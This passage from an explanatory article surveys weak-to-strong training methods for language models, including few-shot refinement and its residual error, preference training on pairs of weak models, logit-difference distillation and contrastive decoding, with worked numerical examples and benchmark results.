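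The researchers wanted the students to represent women better, but every demonstration was about a woman, so the students also learned to write about women more often. GPT-3.5 already made women the main characters in 71% of its stories about these jobs, and training on the improved biographies raised that to 96%. The demonstrations fit both "represent women well" and "always write about a woman", and correcting their facts did not show which one the developer meant.

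Weak text in a prompt can also lower a strong model's accuracy without any training. In one of *Allspark*'s experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model took turns reasoning through problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.0% in mathematics and from 81.2% to 79.7% in logical reasoning. The samples were small, at 128 questions each, but the drop is a reason not to include the teacher's answer in the prompt when the strong model is given the same question.

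Refinement also fails when the strong model lacks the concept or the facts. Suppose a weak model has learned a company's refund rules and mostly states them correctly. A strong model that has never seen the rules can copy the tone of five examples, but it will make up any rules those examples don't mention. Plain training on all the weak answers could have taught it the rules. Refinement discards the weak model's knowledge along with its mistakes, so it helps only if the strong model knows more about nearly everything that matters.

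### The error that refinement leaves

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, is less optimistic. It argues that refinement, like plain training, leaves an error that more data can't remove. With a fixed number of examples in the prompt, the strong model almost always keeps some weight on the wrong concepts, and this affects the refined answers.

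Suppose the odds again start at 4:1 against the pirate, but each example is only twice as likely to come from a pirate as from an ordinary speaker. After five examples the odds are 32:4, or 8:1 in the pirate's favor, so one refined answer in nine will be in an ordinary voice. Collecting a million more answers with the same prompts won't change that share, and a student that fits them perfectly will drop the persona just as often. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the error from wrong concepts disappears only as the prompt gets longer, because in practice the prompt holds only a handful of examples.

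The later paper shows that a better method is possible in principle by describing one that identifies concepts explicitly. The developer separates the strong model's answers into concepts, does the same for the weak teacher's, and matches each weak concept to the strong one it most resembles. The final model uses the strong model's version of each concept, in the proportions found in the teacher's answers. Under the paper's assumptions, its error goes to zero with more data. The paper doesn't present this method as practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning, where nobody knows how to list a model's concepts.

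They did try a simple version on the persona task, sorting GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters and training the model on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The model learned the persona fully and kept its accuracy, while refinement kept the accuracy but transferred less of the persona. This was an easy test, though, because clustering could only work if some of GPT-4o-mini's answers were already in the right persona.

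On GSM8K, refinement again beat plain training, but GPT-3.5 learned more from solutions written by GPT-4o. Somerstep and colleagues treat the GPT-4o run as a stand-in for the ideal result. The comparison probably overstates how far refinement fell short, because GPT-4o is better at math than GPT-3.5, which may have learned something new from its solutions.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

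Other methods use weak models' answers without training the student to imitate them. Geng and colleagues paired each weak answer with one from an even weaker model and trained the student to prefer the better of the two, using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The same weak answers that had lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average when used as demonstrations now raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5. A larger experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned Llama, as the student. Training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. This was slightly more than the 63.0 it reached with its developers' own preference data, which relied on much larger models. However, the 3-billion-parameter teacher was not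 weaker than the student on average, since it averaged 57.5 and scored twice as high on MATH. The result with a weaker pair is more convincing because that teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored only 66.2% on GSM8K, compared with the student's 76.0%. Training the student to prefer its answers over those of a half-billion-parameter model still raised the student's score to 79.8%.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier whose accuracy depends on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. If one teacher is more accurate than the other, the difference between their parameters points partly toward the correct ones, however poor both teachers are. The teachers' errors also affect the student, but in a model with many parameters they are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors, so the student usually improves if training stops in time. The difference doesn't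 determine when training should stop, though. When the researchers trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, its average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, add such a difference directly to the strong model's predictions. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers build a target for the student from three sets of logits:

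target = softmax[ z_strong + α (z_better − z_worse) ]

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that at some point the strong model checks its work with a probability of 25%, the better weak model with 20% and the worse one with about 6%. In odds, these are 1:3, 1:4 and 1:16. The better weak model's odds are four times the worse one's, so with α = 1 the strong model's odds are multiplied by four, which gives a target of 4:3, or 57%. The target is more than twice the strong model's original probability, even though both weak models check less often than the strong model does. The strong model then writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities toward the target at each token, so it never learns from text that a weak model wrote.

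This raised Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics competitions from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the weak pair, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, scored only 14.9% and 1.7%. Some of the gain may have come from concentrating the student's probability on fewer tokens. A larger model usually assigns more probability to its top choices than a very small one, so adding the difference may work partly like lowering the temperature, which was 1 in every test. Comparing the 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning raised the average much more, to 51.8%, whereas training directly toward the improved model raised it to only 46.5%. But the improved model scored 48.8% and had learned from correct answers, so it was not weaker than the student, although it was smaller.

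Contrastive decoding uses a similar difference to write better demonstrations. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a weak model before and after preference training jointly chooses each token, with the score

log p_after − (1 − α) log p_before

Contrastive decoding favors tokens that preference training made more likely. It excludes tokens to which the trained model assigns very low probability, because a large ratio between two tiny probabilities means little. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary answers from the improved Qwen teacher had barely changed its AlpacaEval 2 score. Answers written with contrastive decoding raised the score from 32.3% to 38.7%, and a further round of preference training raised it to 43.0%. The model's GSM8K score went from 80.4% to 80.2%, so the gains were probably mostly in how it presented its answers.

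### Consequences for the four premises

The pirate experiments help show where the fourth premise, that a student trained on weak answers keeps using its own knowledge, fails. With a few weak answers in its prompt, the strong model adopted their style but still used its own facts. It became less accurate when the researchers trained it on such answers. The model could evidently infer what the developer wanted, so the loss of accuracy came from training it to reproduce the text.

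Refinement avoids that damage, but it depends more heavily on the first premise, because the strong model has to supply everything in the refined answers except the style. It also changes the third premise, because the teacher only has to write a handful of answers whose purpose is clear and whose mistakes don't form a pattern, rather than thousands of acceptable ones. Methods based on differences only need one weak model to be better than another in the way the developer cares about. If both models wrongly attribute the phases of the Moon to the Earth's shadow, the error largely cancels out, but a mistake that only the better model makes will be reinforced.

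None of these experiments started from a base model. Lin and colleagues' results with three sample answers suggest that base models can also follow a few examples, so refinement may well work on them.

If a handful of examples is enough, however, a developer can usually write them by hand, or at least correct the weak model's. For example, it's easy to write five pirate-style answers that name the right actors. A weak teacher is then useful mainly for tasks where people can't reliably write or check even five good answers. On those tasks, people would also struggle to notice if all five answers contained the same mistake.
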